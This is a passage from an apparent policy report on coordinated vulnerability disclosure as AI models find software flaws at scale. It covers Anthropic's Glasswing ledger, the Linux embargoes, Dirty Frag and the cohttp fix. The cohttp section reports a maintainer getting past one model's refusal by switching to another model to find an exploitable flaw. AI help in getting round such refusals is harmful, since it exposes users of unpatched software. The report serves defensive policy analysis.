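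Even when one group is already exploiting a flaw, a leak could bring in many other attackers, as may have happened with Exchange in 2021. If 27 national teams and ENISA all held details of an unpatched flaw for 30 days, the chance that at least one of them would leak it is about 15% at the invented leak rate used earlier. Manion's experience suggests that government response teams are more reliable than most recipients, but the calculation doesn't include the risk of a break-in at the shared platform, which could expose many flaws at once.

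Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but moved most of the detail to later reports. They also required manufacturers to send the reports directly to a national team as well as to ENISA, and let manufacturers ask for a delay. It isn't clear how much the letters influenced these changes, and the draft already let ENISA hold back a report on security grounds. The result partly meets the experts' request, since the full description is not due until a remedy exists. The experts also wanted a ban on governments using the reports for intelligence work, but Articles 14 and 16, which govern the reports, don't expressly include one.

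### How the two laws differ

| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A supplier learns of a flaw in its product, exploited or not | A manufacturer learns that attackers have exploited a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| Content | Product, version, technical characteristics and likely harm | An outline at first, with the full description due after a remedy exists |
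| Sharing | Police ministry and CNCERT/CC, then CNCERT/CC's partners | Response teams in countries where the product is sold, with possible delays |
| Intelligence use | No express ban | No express ban in the reporting articles |

The Chinese rules create a greater information hazard than the European ones, even though the European deadline is shorter, because a Chinese report can contain technical details of a flaw that no attacker has found. The European early warning concerns a flaw that somebody is already exploiting, and it mostly creates an attention hazard.

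### What an AI laboratory has to expect

Neither law appears to require a laboratory outside China to tell a government about an unexploited flaw it finds in someone else's product, but its private report may start the reporting deadline for the company that receives it. If a Chinese company maintained Larch and agreed to a 90-day embargo, the ministry could have the details for 88 of those days. If the company instead released a patch nine days after the report, the average Cary and Del Rosso cite for 2018–2019, the ministry would have the details for only seven days before the patch. The laboratory can therefore reduce the risk by sending a tested fix with its report.

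A finding may have to be reported to the Chinese government even if a laboratory shares it only with companies outside China. Cary and Del Rosso read the rules as applying to any company doing business in China, and they found a handful of foreign firms that were reporting flaws in their own products. A cloud provider that learns early about the flaw in Larch may have to report it if its own products contain the library. By contrast, a laboratory that briefs governments voluntarily, as OpenAI did about the PHP flaws, can decide which governments to tell and when.

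A laboratory in China has less freedom to choose whom it tells about a flaw. It may tell a foreign maintainer but not foreign downstream defenders, and after Alibaba's suspension it would be unwise to report to the ministry last.

AI models also make it harder to say when a company has learned of a flaw. Duan and Xie describe a duty to verify suspected flaws and then report the relevant ones, but The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* says the same provision requires vendors to share all vulnerability reports. A maintainer who receives 200 unchecked reports from a model could therefore have two days to confirm them all, or two days to report each flaw after confirming it.

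In Europe, a laboratory's proof of concept doesn't trigger a report, because the laboratory isn't a malicious actor. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw that it finds and patches before anyone exploits it. But if attackers rediscover and exploit the flaw during an embargo, the manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the attacks. A laboratory that agrees to a long embargo should therefore plan for governments to learn of the flaw before the embargo ends.

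The laboratory can itself become a manufacturer. If it sells a downloadable coding tool that contains Larch, and attackers exploit the flaw in that tool, it will probably have to report. Its position is less clear if it offers the model only through a website, since the Act applies to products and not to every online service. It is also uncertain whether a laboratory that spends years repairing a particular open-source project would count as one of its stewards.

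## Anthropic's restricted partner programme and public ledger of findings

By November 2026, Anthropic had sent open-source maintainers more than 5,000 reports of flaws, and it knew of fixes for about one in eight. Anthropic has to keep thousands of unrelated flaws secret at once, whereas the Meltdown embargo covered a few related ones. It also has to show the public enough to be believed.

### Who received the model

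On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use the model to scan both their own code and open-source code.

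Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was good at attacking software as well as checking it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic's previous best model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to prevent misuse, and it expected other companies to have similar models before long. The restricted programme was meant to give defenders time to fix their software first.

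A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and that the group had reportedly not used the model for cybersecurity. Neither account suggests that the group saw any of the flaws Anthropic had found. But anyone with the model could search for the same flaws, so keeping the findings secret depends partly on controlling access to the model.

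In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They were in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security standards before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, which now receives European manufacturers' reports of exploited flaws, was also due to join. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme that qualifying security professionals can apply to join.

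### The confidentiality terms

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, passing them to Anthropic and not to other defenders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the partners themselves had asked for these terms. They had reason to, since a company that has just found hundreds of flaws in its own products won't want anyone else discussing them. None of these accounts quotes the agreement, so it is unclear whether a partner that found the flaw in Larch could have told Larch's maintainer directly.

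In May, Anthropic loosened the terms to let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they followed the norms of coordinated disclosure. A spokesperson quoted in Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* said the company fully supported partners who shared findings outside the programme "to triage vulnerabilities".

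Anthropic told its partners about the change in the days before Congressman Josh Gottheimer released his letter, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. The letter therefore probably wasn't the cause, though Anthropic was already under pressure from regulators and other lawmakers. Gottheimer's office presents the change as a response to the letter in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

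Gottheimer argued that many organisations run the same software but few of them had the model. A large hospital that learns of a flaw should be able to warn smaller hospitals that use the same system. American Banker makes a similar point about community banks, which had no member in the programme's named group and depended on JPMorganChase to pass on what it found.

The main argument against wider sharing is that most recipients cannot repair the flaw. If the large hospital warned 20 others about an unfixed flaw in their records software, those hospitals could restrict access to the system or monitor it more closely, but they would still need the vendor to fix it. At the invented leak rate used earlier, sharing the warning with 20 organisations for 30 days creates an 11% chance of a leak. That risk may be worth accepting if attacks have begun or a good temporary defence exists, but it is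 harder to justify if recipients cannot act on the warning. Gottheimer himself wanted "an appropriate vetting process" for recipients.

As reported, the revised terms allow a partner to warn others but do not require it to, so a small bank's protection may depend on whether its larger competitors choose to warn it. The Next Web notes that critics wanted more organisations to have access to the model, which would let them look for flaws without waiting for a partner's warning.

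### From candidate to patch

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, using the model to find suspected flaws, or candidates. Some candidates go to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other candidates directly to maintainers without this independent check. The maintainer decides whether to write a patch, and Anthropic publishes the details when the disclosure window closes. For everything reported in 2026, the window normally closes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

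The table compares the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May with the 2 November version from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
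| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The dashboard's headline calls the reported flaws "disclosed", which is easy to misread as "made public". In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out to other open-source developers that the word means reported to maintainers.

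On both dates, most reports had not gone through the outside firms, and Anthropic warns that these direct reports may include false positives. In May, it said maintainers had asked for such reports. The November text lists these requests as only one reason for reporting directly.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November. This figure overstates how many findings were new and useful, because it includes flaws that were already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. According to Garrity's post for the security company VulnCheck, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received five findings, and only one proved to be a vulnerability. Five findings from one project are too few to compare with 6,376, but maintainers judge whether a bug matters in practice, while the firms mainly judge whether it is real.

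#### Why so few patches

Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about 3. Reports that had passed outside review grew by between 8 and 9 a day, so unreviewed reports do not account for the whole difference. Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals before the November update, so it was sending reports somewhat faster than 21 a day.

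In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day window, Anthropic was probably missing fixes that maintainers released without an advisory, and the maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average includes only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases.

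The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days had run out by 20 August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for those 1,596 reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, false alarms or fixes that Anthropic missed, but probably not all of them. The most likely explanation is that maintainers are overloaded, and a deadline does not give them more time to write patches.

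In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details while asking to be trusted. The shortage of maintainers' time could explain the low number less suspiciously, but he is right that outsiders could not check this explanation. Anthropic can't just publish the details, because attackers would read them too.

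### A growing stock of secrets

On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch, about three times as many as in May. The outside firms had also confirmed up to 4,147 findings that Anthropic had not yet reported, though the actual number was lower because some were duplicates of known flaws.

A thief would value this collection more than a list of unconfirmed candidates, because many entries include reproduction steps and a proof of concept, and specialists have already separated thousands of real flaws from the false ones. Valsorda expects that having to do this sorting would slow attackers too. Anthropic and the firms each hold many findings in one place, so a single break-in could expose flaws in hundreds of unrelated projects.

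The invented rates used earlier illustrate how a larger stock of unfixed flaws raises the risk of exposure. If one person at each of the 680 projects knew of an unfixed flaw, and each leaked once every 5,000 days on average, there would be a leak about once a week. If outsiders had a 0.2% chance of rediscovering each of the 4,458 flaws on any given day, they would find about nine a day. Even if each maintainer were very reliable, flaws would still leak steadily from the stock as a whole. The true rates are unknown, and many of the flaws are probably too minor for anybody to look for.

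There is some evidence of rediscovery. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, about 9% of the 202 fixed findings then in the ledger. The share is probably lower among all findings, because flaws that are already patched are quicker to publish. Developers may also have fixed some of the 18 during routine work, without knowing they were security flaws.

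Holding reports back until maintainers have time limits how many people know about a flaw, but no one can fix it in the meantime. Sending everything at once would tell more people without producing many more patches. Anthropic says it agrees a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings, and includes a candidate patch where it can. Including patches is probably more useful, since it reduces the work causing the delay.

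### How the ledger works

Anthropic's public ledger is meant to prove that the findings exist without describing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different string. No one knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find a second document that produces the same string.

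Suppose Anthropic writes up the flaw in Larch and publishes only the write-up's hash in the ledger. After the disclosure window closes, it publishes the write-up. Anyone can then hash the write-up and check that the result matches the one in the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic has not altered the write-up since it posted the hash.

A hash hides a document's contents only if people cannot guess them. If the document contained only the name Larch and the word "critical", someone could hash every likely combination until one matched. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each document contains much more, including a full description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a fingerprint of the proof of concept, so nobody could realistically guess all of it.

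The ledger reveals more about each finding as it moves through the process:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer is told | The hash and the date of commitment |
| After the report is sent | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| When the window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a page that links to any public advisory and to the original document |

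If Anthropic withdraws a finding before publication, the hash and the date stay in the ledger but the contents remain hidden.

Carlini and colleagues, who published the first hashes in April, acknowledge that a hashed file could be empty and that readers can't check until Anthropic reveals it. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, and readers can't tell how many of the hidden ones describe real flaws. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public, so independent proof of the date requires an old copy of the ledger. Hashes therefore meet Schneier's objection only for findings that Anthropic has published.

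### What an outsider could learn

An attacker can learn from the totals that widely used open-source software has thousands of unfixed flaws, but most attackers would have assumed that already. The totals don't show which of the 680 projects are affected.

Claude's severity ratings are a rough guide at best. By November, Claude had rated 302 of the firm-reviewed findings as critical, and the firms agreed on 170 (56%). Across all the findings they reviewed, the firms gave the same rating as Claude 88% of the time, mostly because both rated so many as high. Maintainers have been more sceptical. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one group of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A rating would help an attacker choose between known targets, but the ledger doesn't name the target until the window closes.

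An attacker could learn more from the dates in the ledger by combining them with other information. Outsiders recognised the Meltdown fix in 2017 partly because Linux developers were working in an unusual hurry, and an attacker could look for similar activity around those dates. Reports go to hundreds of projects, so this search would produce many false matches. Anyone following a project could also see the unusual activity without the ledger.

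The lists of published flaws may give attackers a bigger hint than the hidden entries. If a project appears in them many times, Anthropic's models have clearly examined it extensively, and an attacker might guess that more reports are pending. But the project has also fixed many of its flaws, so it may now be a harder target. Anthropic could hardly avoid giving this hint, since users need to know about the patches.

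Anthropic was less discreet in April than it is now. Carlini and colleagues sorted their hashes by the kind of software affected, such as web browsers and cryptography libraries, and in one case named both the product and the general type of flaw. By FIRST's terms, that entry revealed more than an advance announcement should. The product was so large that the hint probably saved attackers little work, but the later ledger shows that Anthropic could make the same kind of commitment without the hint.

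Overall, the ledger appears to be only a minor attention hazard. It has also given critics enough information to hold Anthropic to its deadlines.

### The overdue findings

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed the programme closely. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) used the published dates to calculate that ten hidden findings had passed the 90-day deadline by 9 June and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. The ledger had gained no new findings in almost three weeks. It showed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic's dashboard counted 88 public advisories, and it left out a flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April.

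Garrity also found the disclosure policy contradictory. In one sentence, Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, "whichever comes first", but in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If Larch's maintainer released a patch on day 80, Anthropic would publish that day under the first sentence, but generally not until day 125 under the second. The two are compatible if Anthropic means to publish a short notice first and the full account later, but the policy does not define the difference. The 2027 version of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the periods but keeps both sentences.

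By September, Anthropic had added many more findings, but Garrity still could not reconcile the 421 patched flaws on the dashboard with the 202 in the ledger. Some of the missing ones may have been in the 45-day wait after a patch. He also complained that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in large batches, so a finding's listed disclosure date could be earlier than the day the public first saw it.

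He also made a weaker inference, doubting the high share of findings that the firms had confirmed because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details, because the edited document has a new hash and needs a new entry. So some of the 245 withdrawn entries were probably real flaws whose write-ups had been corrected. In November, though, Anthropic admitted that many reported findings had been duplicates of its own, which supports his broader complaint that it had not checked its data carefully enough.

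Anthropic says it publishes slowly because full details would put users at risk before they had installed patches. That is a good reason to wait after a patch is released, but a less convincing one for letting a deadline pass without explanation, because deadlines exist for cases in which no patch has come. The old policy allowed a 14-day extension for a maintainer who was making progress, and let Anthropic change deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Thousands of reports arriving at once might count as extenuating, but Anthropic also promised in the policy to explain such changes to those involved.

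On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity findings were past the deadline and still secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days, after which Anthropic will publish the reports on the dashboard. The document doesn't give the number of overdue findings, and it leaves unclear whether publication can start in mid-December, when the first extensions end, or only on 1 January 2027, when the new policy takes effect.

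In the same announcement, Anthropic shortens the window for future reports to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because it is seeing more flaws rediscovered and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. By that reasoning, the overdue flaws are the ones attackers are most likely to have found already. A flaw reported on 22 May would have stayed secret for 208 days by mid-December, almost as long as the Meltdown embargo was meant to last.

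Even so, publishing the overdue reports without warning would have been worse than giving a final extension. Earlier deadlines had passed without consequence, so maintainers had little reason to expect this one to be enforced. The extra 30 days give them a last chance to finish a patch, or at least to prepare advice for users who will have to manage without one.

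## Fixing flaws in public: the cohttp case and private distribution lists

A maintainer can reveal a flaw by fixing it. Most open-source projects write, review and test changes in public, so a fix is often visible days before users can install it. Linux developers had this problem with Meltdown.

Fixing a flaw in private is possible but difficult. Bressers (2026) points out in *Dear Open Source Developers* that a maintainer can't put a secret fix in the public repository, and so loses the automatic tests that run there. The maintainer also can't ask the project's usual volunteers to review it. Bressers thinks most embargoes leak because somebody forgets one of the many steps, and choosing trustworthy recipients does little to prevent that. According to the Linux kernel rules, a small closed group's fix is also likely to be worse, because the group may overlook legitimate uses of the code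 and can do less testing.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, offers a partial solution called a temporary private fork, a hidden copy of the project where invited people can prepare a fix. GitHub has traditionally not given outside testing services access to these forks. The fix becomes public once the maintainer merges it into the main code, so a release has to follow almost immediately.

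A project can manage this for one serious flaw a year, but many now receive far more reports. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, wrote in response to Madhavapeddy that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three quarters contained something worth looking at, so he couldn't ignore them. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects and started the mailing-list discussion that Coopersmith joined, said in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

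### The cohttp fix of August 2026

Cohttp is a library that handles web requests for programs written in OCaml. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor and a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, helped fix a security flaw in Cohttp that Sapphire Livingstone had reported. They worked through a public pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read and discuss. The release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credits three other reviewers and a coordinator. A small project would give up a lot of help by keeping such a fix secret.

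Madhavapeddy says that discussing such a fix normally takes a few days and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. This time, his website began receiving probes for the flaw about ten minutes after the fix became public. He concluded that automated programs were watching public repositories for security fixes.

This was also the flaw that his AI agents found from only a rough idea of its subject. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), he says he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available". Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. One developer's safeguards will not stop an attacker who can switch to another developer's model.

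If a rumour is enough, hiding the fix protects users only if the people preparing it also keep quiet about its subject. A private fork wouldn't help if somebody mentioned the affected feature in a chat room while looking for a reviewer.

### How much the case proves

Madhavapeddy's report of the probes is one maintainer's experience, and timing alone doesn't prove that the fix caused them. The flaw was a common type, and automated scanners constantly check every website they can reach for such flaws. Maintainers who see nothing unusual after publishing a fix are also unlikely to write about it.

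How strongly the ten-minute gap suggests watchers depends on how often such probes reached the site before. If they arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, the chance of seeing at least one in any ten minutes is 1 − e^(−λ/6). This chance is 0.7% for a site that gets one a day, 15% for one an hour and 63% for six an hour. The evidence of watchers is therefore strong if the site rarely saw these probes, and weakens to almost nothing as they become more frequent.

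Attackers probably used public fixes this way before AI agents were common. Duo's *Scanning Activity for Apache Flaw Began Before Public Disclosure* reports that in 2021, attackers began scanning for a flaw in the Apache web server five days after its fix entered the public code and two days before the announcement. If both cases are what they seem, the delay has shrunk from days to minutes, but two cases can't establish a trend.

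A controlled test would need decoy servers running a library with no real users. Researchers would record the servers' traffic for several weeks, then publish changes to the library at random times, some resembling security fixes and others routine maintenance. They would decide in advance which requests counted as a response. If probes increased after the apparent security fixes but not after the routine changes, that would show that someone was reading the code and acting on it.

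Madhavapeddy's claim about hints is easier to believe than his explanation of the probes, because he could see what his agents found but had to guess why strangers were probing his site. But the test wasn't blind, so he may have steered the agents without meaning to. The agents might also have found the flaw without a hint, as Livingstone presumably did.

A proper test of hints would use many flaws in many projects, and the person running the agents wouldn't know where the flaws were. Some agents would get no hint, some a vague but accurate one, and some a false one about code with no known flaw. Comparing the first two groups would show how much a rumour helps, and the third would show how often agents report a flaw merely because they expect one. The earlier experiments on how much descriptions help gave agents accurate information, which is more than a rumour usually provides.

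### Private notice for Linux distributions

The best-known private arrangement for preparing fixes is linux-distros, a members-only mailing list shared by Linux distributors, which include both companies and volunteer groups. Members have included Debian, Red Hat, SUSE and Ubuntu. The published membership criteria have long required a distribution to have users outside its own organisation and a public record of fixing security flaws promptly, and have excluded distributions that only rebuild another distribution.

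The kernel's own security team is a separate group with different rules, as the Linux kernel documentation explains:

| | Kernel security team | linux-distros |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fix the flaw | Prepare updates for users |
| Embargo starts | When a fix is ready | At the first message, whether or not a fix exists |
| Maximum embargo | 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases | 14 days |
| When to contact it | At the start | After the maintainers accept a fix |

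The two groups' embargoes start at different points, so one can end before a fix is ready. If a reporter writes to both groups on the same day and the fix takes 20 days, the linux-distros embargo ends six days before the fix is available. The kernel team therefore tells reporters not to contact the distributions until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

Both limits are short compared with the 90 days that companies have traditionally allowed, but the distributions tend to use most of the time they are given. Openwall, the project that runs the list, recorded three embargoes from early 2026 that lasted 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days. The longest covered several flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security feature. It was due to end on 3 March, then on 10 March, but lasted until 12 March because members were waiting for the patches to appear in Torvalds's version of the code.

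By September 2026, the kernel team had added a stricter rule for flaws found with AI. Reporters must treat these flaws as public because, in the team's experience, several researchers tend to find them at once, often on the same day. Torvalds had proposed such a rule on the kernel's mailing list in May. Reporters still shouldn't publish a reproducer, the code or input that triggers the flaw, but should offer to send it privately. The rule therefore accepts the attention and idea hazards of disclosure but limits the data hazard.

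This removes most of the control an AI laboratory would normally have over who hears first. The rule makes sense for flaws that anyone could find with a widely available model, but less so for a flaw that only an unreleased model can find, because a public report would give attackers information they might not otherwise have had for months. The kernel team does tell reporters to write privately if they are unsure whether something qualifies as a security bug, which leaves a little room for judgement.

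### Dirty Frag, May 2026

In late April 2026, researchers at the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel. The exploit became public before Linux distributions had patches ready. In the podcast episode *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026), two of the researchers discussed what went wrong. Another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, quickly saw that the fix was incomplete.

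Kim found two related flaws, together called Dirty Frag. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*, the flaws affected all major distributions and could let someone with local access to a machine take full control of it. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* reports that he told the kernel maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the public mailing list for the kernel's networking code. On 7 May he gave linux-distros the full details and an exploit, with public disclosure planned for 12 May.

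The embargo failed on 7 May, the day it began, when an outsider published details and an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then published everything, with the distributions' agreement, while one flaw still had no released patch. The next morning Kroah-Hartman, the senior kernel developer, confirmed that the other was fixed (Greg KH, 2026, in *Dirty Frag*). As with Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws shared an embargo, and users lost protection for both when outsiders worked out one.

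A developer known as SiCk soon said he had published one of the exploits without any inside information. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026), he says he worked from the public fix after another researcher had publicly compared it to Copy Fail. He says he had no contact with anyone on linux-distros and didn't know the planned date, and he apologised to Kim. His account is plausible because the fix was already public, but it covers only his own exploit and doesn't rule out a leak elsewhere.

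If he is right, nobody on the private list broke a promise. Its members were keeping secret the importance of a public change, and an outsider noticed it himself. A developer who signs as Jason had made the same objection in 2022, arguing that any attacker who reads the code learns of the flaw once the fix is public, so a further embargo delays only the official announcement. He slightly underrates the announcement, since many defenders wait for one before they act.

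#### Why public fixes are easier to spot

Linux networking developers had long relied on security fixes going unnoticed among thousands of ordinary changes. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, jefftk (2026) argues that this works less well now, partly because people can use models to check every change cheaply and partly because more of the changes are security fixes.

The second reason can make a large difference. Imagine a filter that flags 90% of security fixes and 5% of other changes. If one change in 200 is a security fix, only about 8% of the flagged changes are security fixes. If one in 20 is, the share rises to about 49% with the same filter, and an attacker would waste far less time on false alarms.

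In a quick test, jefftk showed three models the public Dirty Frag fix, and all three identified it as a security patch. When he removed the explanatory text and left only the changed lines, Gemini classified it as definitely a security patch, ChatGPT as probably one, and Claude as probably not. He notes that he ran each model once and used no ordinary changes for comparison. The result suggests that maintainers could make a security fix slightly harder to recognise by writing less about it, though this would also make it harder to review.

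Rediscovery was even faster than the leak. Nine hours after Kim reported one of the flaws, Kuan-Ting Chen reported it independently. Such speed is probably not typical, because Copy Fail had just drawn researchers' attention to that kind of code. But a laboratory that finds a flaw close to a recently publicised one should expect others to find it too.

### What maintainers could do instead

One response is to shorten embargoes and release fixes as soon as they are ready. jefftk favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time, since AI also speeds up defenders. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy similarly sees a need for faster patching and releases. A project that can publish a tested version within an hour of merging a fix has little need to keep the fix secret for longer.

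Users may be slow to install a fix even when it is released quickly. Developers who use cohttp have to rebuild their own programs with the new version, and according to the release notice, some also need to change their code. Organisations that track urgent updates by CVE number may also miss fixes published without one. Craig-Wood says GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a number, up from two or three days, so he has to publish fixes before he gets one.

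The curl project has gone further by asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Bressers supports this because it spares volunteers from working in secret on flaws that few attackers want. He admits that it may help attackers in some cases and that his predictions are speculation. The policy also relies on maintainers judging severity correctly at the start, which is hard. For example, soon after Apache released its 2021 fix, researchers found that the flaw could, in some circumstances, let an attacker run code on the server.

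#### More private preparation

The opposite response is to do more of the development in private, which is one of Madhavapeddy's proposals, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog. This would have prevented the early publication of both the cohttp and Dirty Frag fixes, but it brings back the problems with testing and review. It also needs people, and the OCaml Security Team, which had seven members in the first half of 2026, already handles the language's reports and advisories.

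In May, Fallin and Schneidereit (2026) discussed replacing the advance announcements for Wasmtime, a program that runs code in a protected environment, with a permanent list of organisations that need patches early. Fallin warned that such a list tends to grow because nobody has to justify each member again for each flaw. Schneidereit suggested periodically rebuilding the list from scratch. This would limit leaks but create more work for the volunteers who would have to run the list.

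#### Defences that need no patch

Some defenders can block an attack before they install a fix. The same reader lists virtual patching among Madhavapeddy's ideas. In virtual patching, a company that carries a website's traffic filters out dangerous requests. One such company could protect thousands of sites within hours, including many whose operators never install updates.

In June, researchers decided to publish temporary defences early for a flaw that could overload several web servers. Coopersmith (2026), in *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora*, quotes them explaining that the fixes for some of the products were already public and "any capable AI model" could turn them into an exploit. The researchers had used the public fixes to discover that three other products were vulnerable. Attackers could do the same, so publishing the defences gave them little new information.

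That reasoning wouldn't apply to a flaw with no public fix, because describing what to block also hints at what is wrong. Filtering traffic also wouldn't stop an attack like Dirty Frag, where the attacker is already on the machine. An administrator might instead switch off the vulnerable feature if nobody is using it.

#### Red Hat's case for trust

Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Linux, defended coordinated disclosure on 26 October. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed in finding and exploiting flaws doesn't remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's Spanish article under the same title, *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), adds that once a flaw is found, specialists still have to check it, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and advise operators, and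 that they have to trust each other because they work for different organisations.

This is persuasive for the work that follows a discovery. A faster model doesn't help a hospital decide whether to restart its servers tonight, and maintainers with hundreds of reports need someone to pick out the serious ones. Trust also gives companies a reason to keep an embargo that no court will enforce. Space Rogue, who was angry at a company that published early, thinks customers forget who wrote about a flaw first but remember who couldn't be trusted.

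But trust among insiders doesn't help if outsiders can read the fix. If SiCk's account is accurate, the embargo would have failed within a day even if everyone on linux-distros had kept to it. Under Red Hat's rules, a leak through a public bug tracker ends the embargo, and the company then discloses immediately so that customers know the risk.

Red Hat also has a commercial interest in the process it defends. In another article, Red Hat says it is often "in the middle", turning obscure kernel changes into advice customers can use. Some of the value of that service comes from hearing about flaws early.

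Critics object that private lists favour large distributors. A member of linux-distros can have up to two weeks to build and test an update, while a small company that maintains its own version of Linux starts on the day of disclosure. The small company's customers then have a reason to switch to a bigger supplier, as Joyent's customers had after Meltdown. The membership criteria have a sound purpose, since admitting a distribution with no record of fixing flaws promptly would add risk without protecting many people. But they also exclude some competent organisations that are new or that build Linux only for themselves.

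The disadvantage is greater when the fix is already public. In the week before 7 May, a small distributor could have installed Kim's patches as easily as Red Hat could, but had no particular reason to pick them out from the other changes. An attacker using a model to read every change might have noticed them first.

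## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and OpenAI's staged notification plan

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages when someone visits a site. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws that, under some conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI had spent two months helping to prepare the organisations that would have to respond. No AI laboratory had publicly tried before to help warn so many defenders about one piece of software.

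Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, cites estimates that PHP runs more than 70% of all websites. Headlines in Fortune and The Next Web presented this as the share of websites with the flaws. That was an overstatement, because the danger to a site depended on how its owner had set up the server and, for some attacks, on which application the site used. But both flaws were in parts of PHP that nearly every request uses, so few operators could rule out being vulnerable.

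### A weakness PHP's developers already knew about

In 2024, the security company Quarkslab audited the most critical parts of PHP's code, because there wasn't enough money to audit all of it. The PHP Foundation is the non-profit that pays for much of the work on PHP. Its *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 issues, 17 of them with security implications. While fixing one of these, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of the problem behind one of the October flaws.

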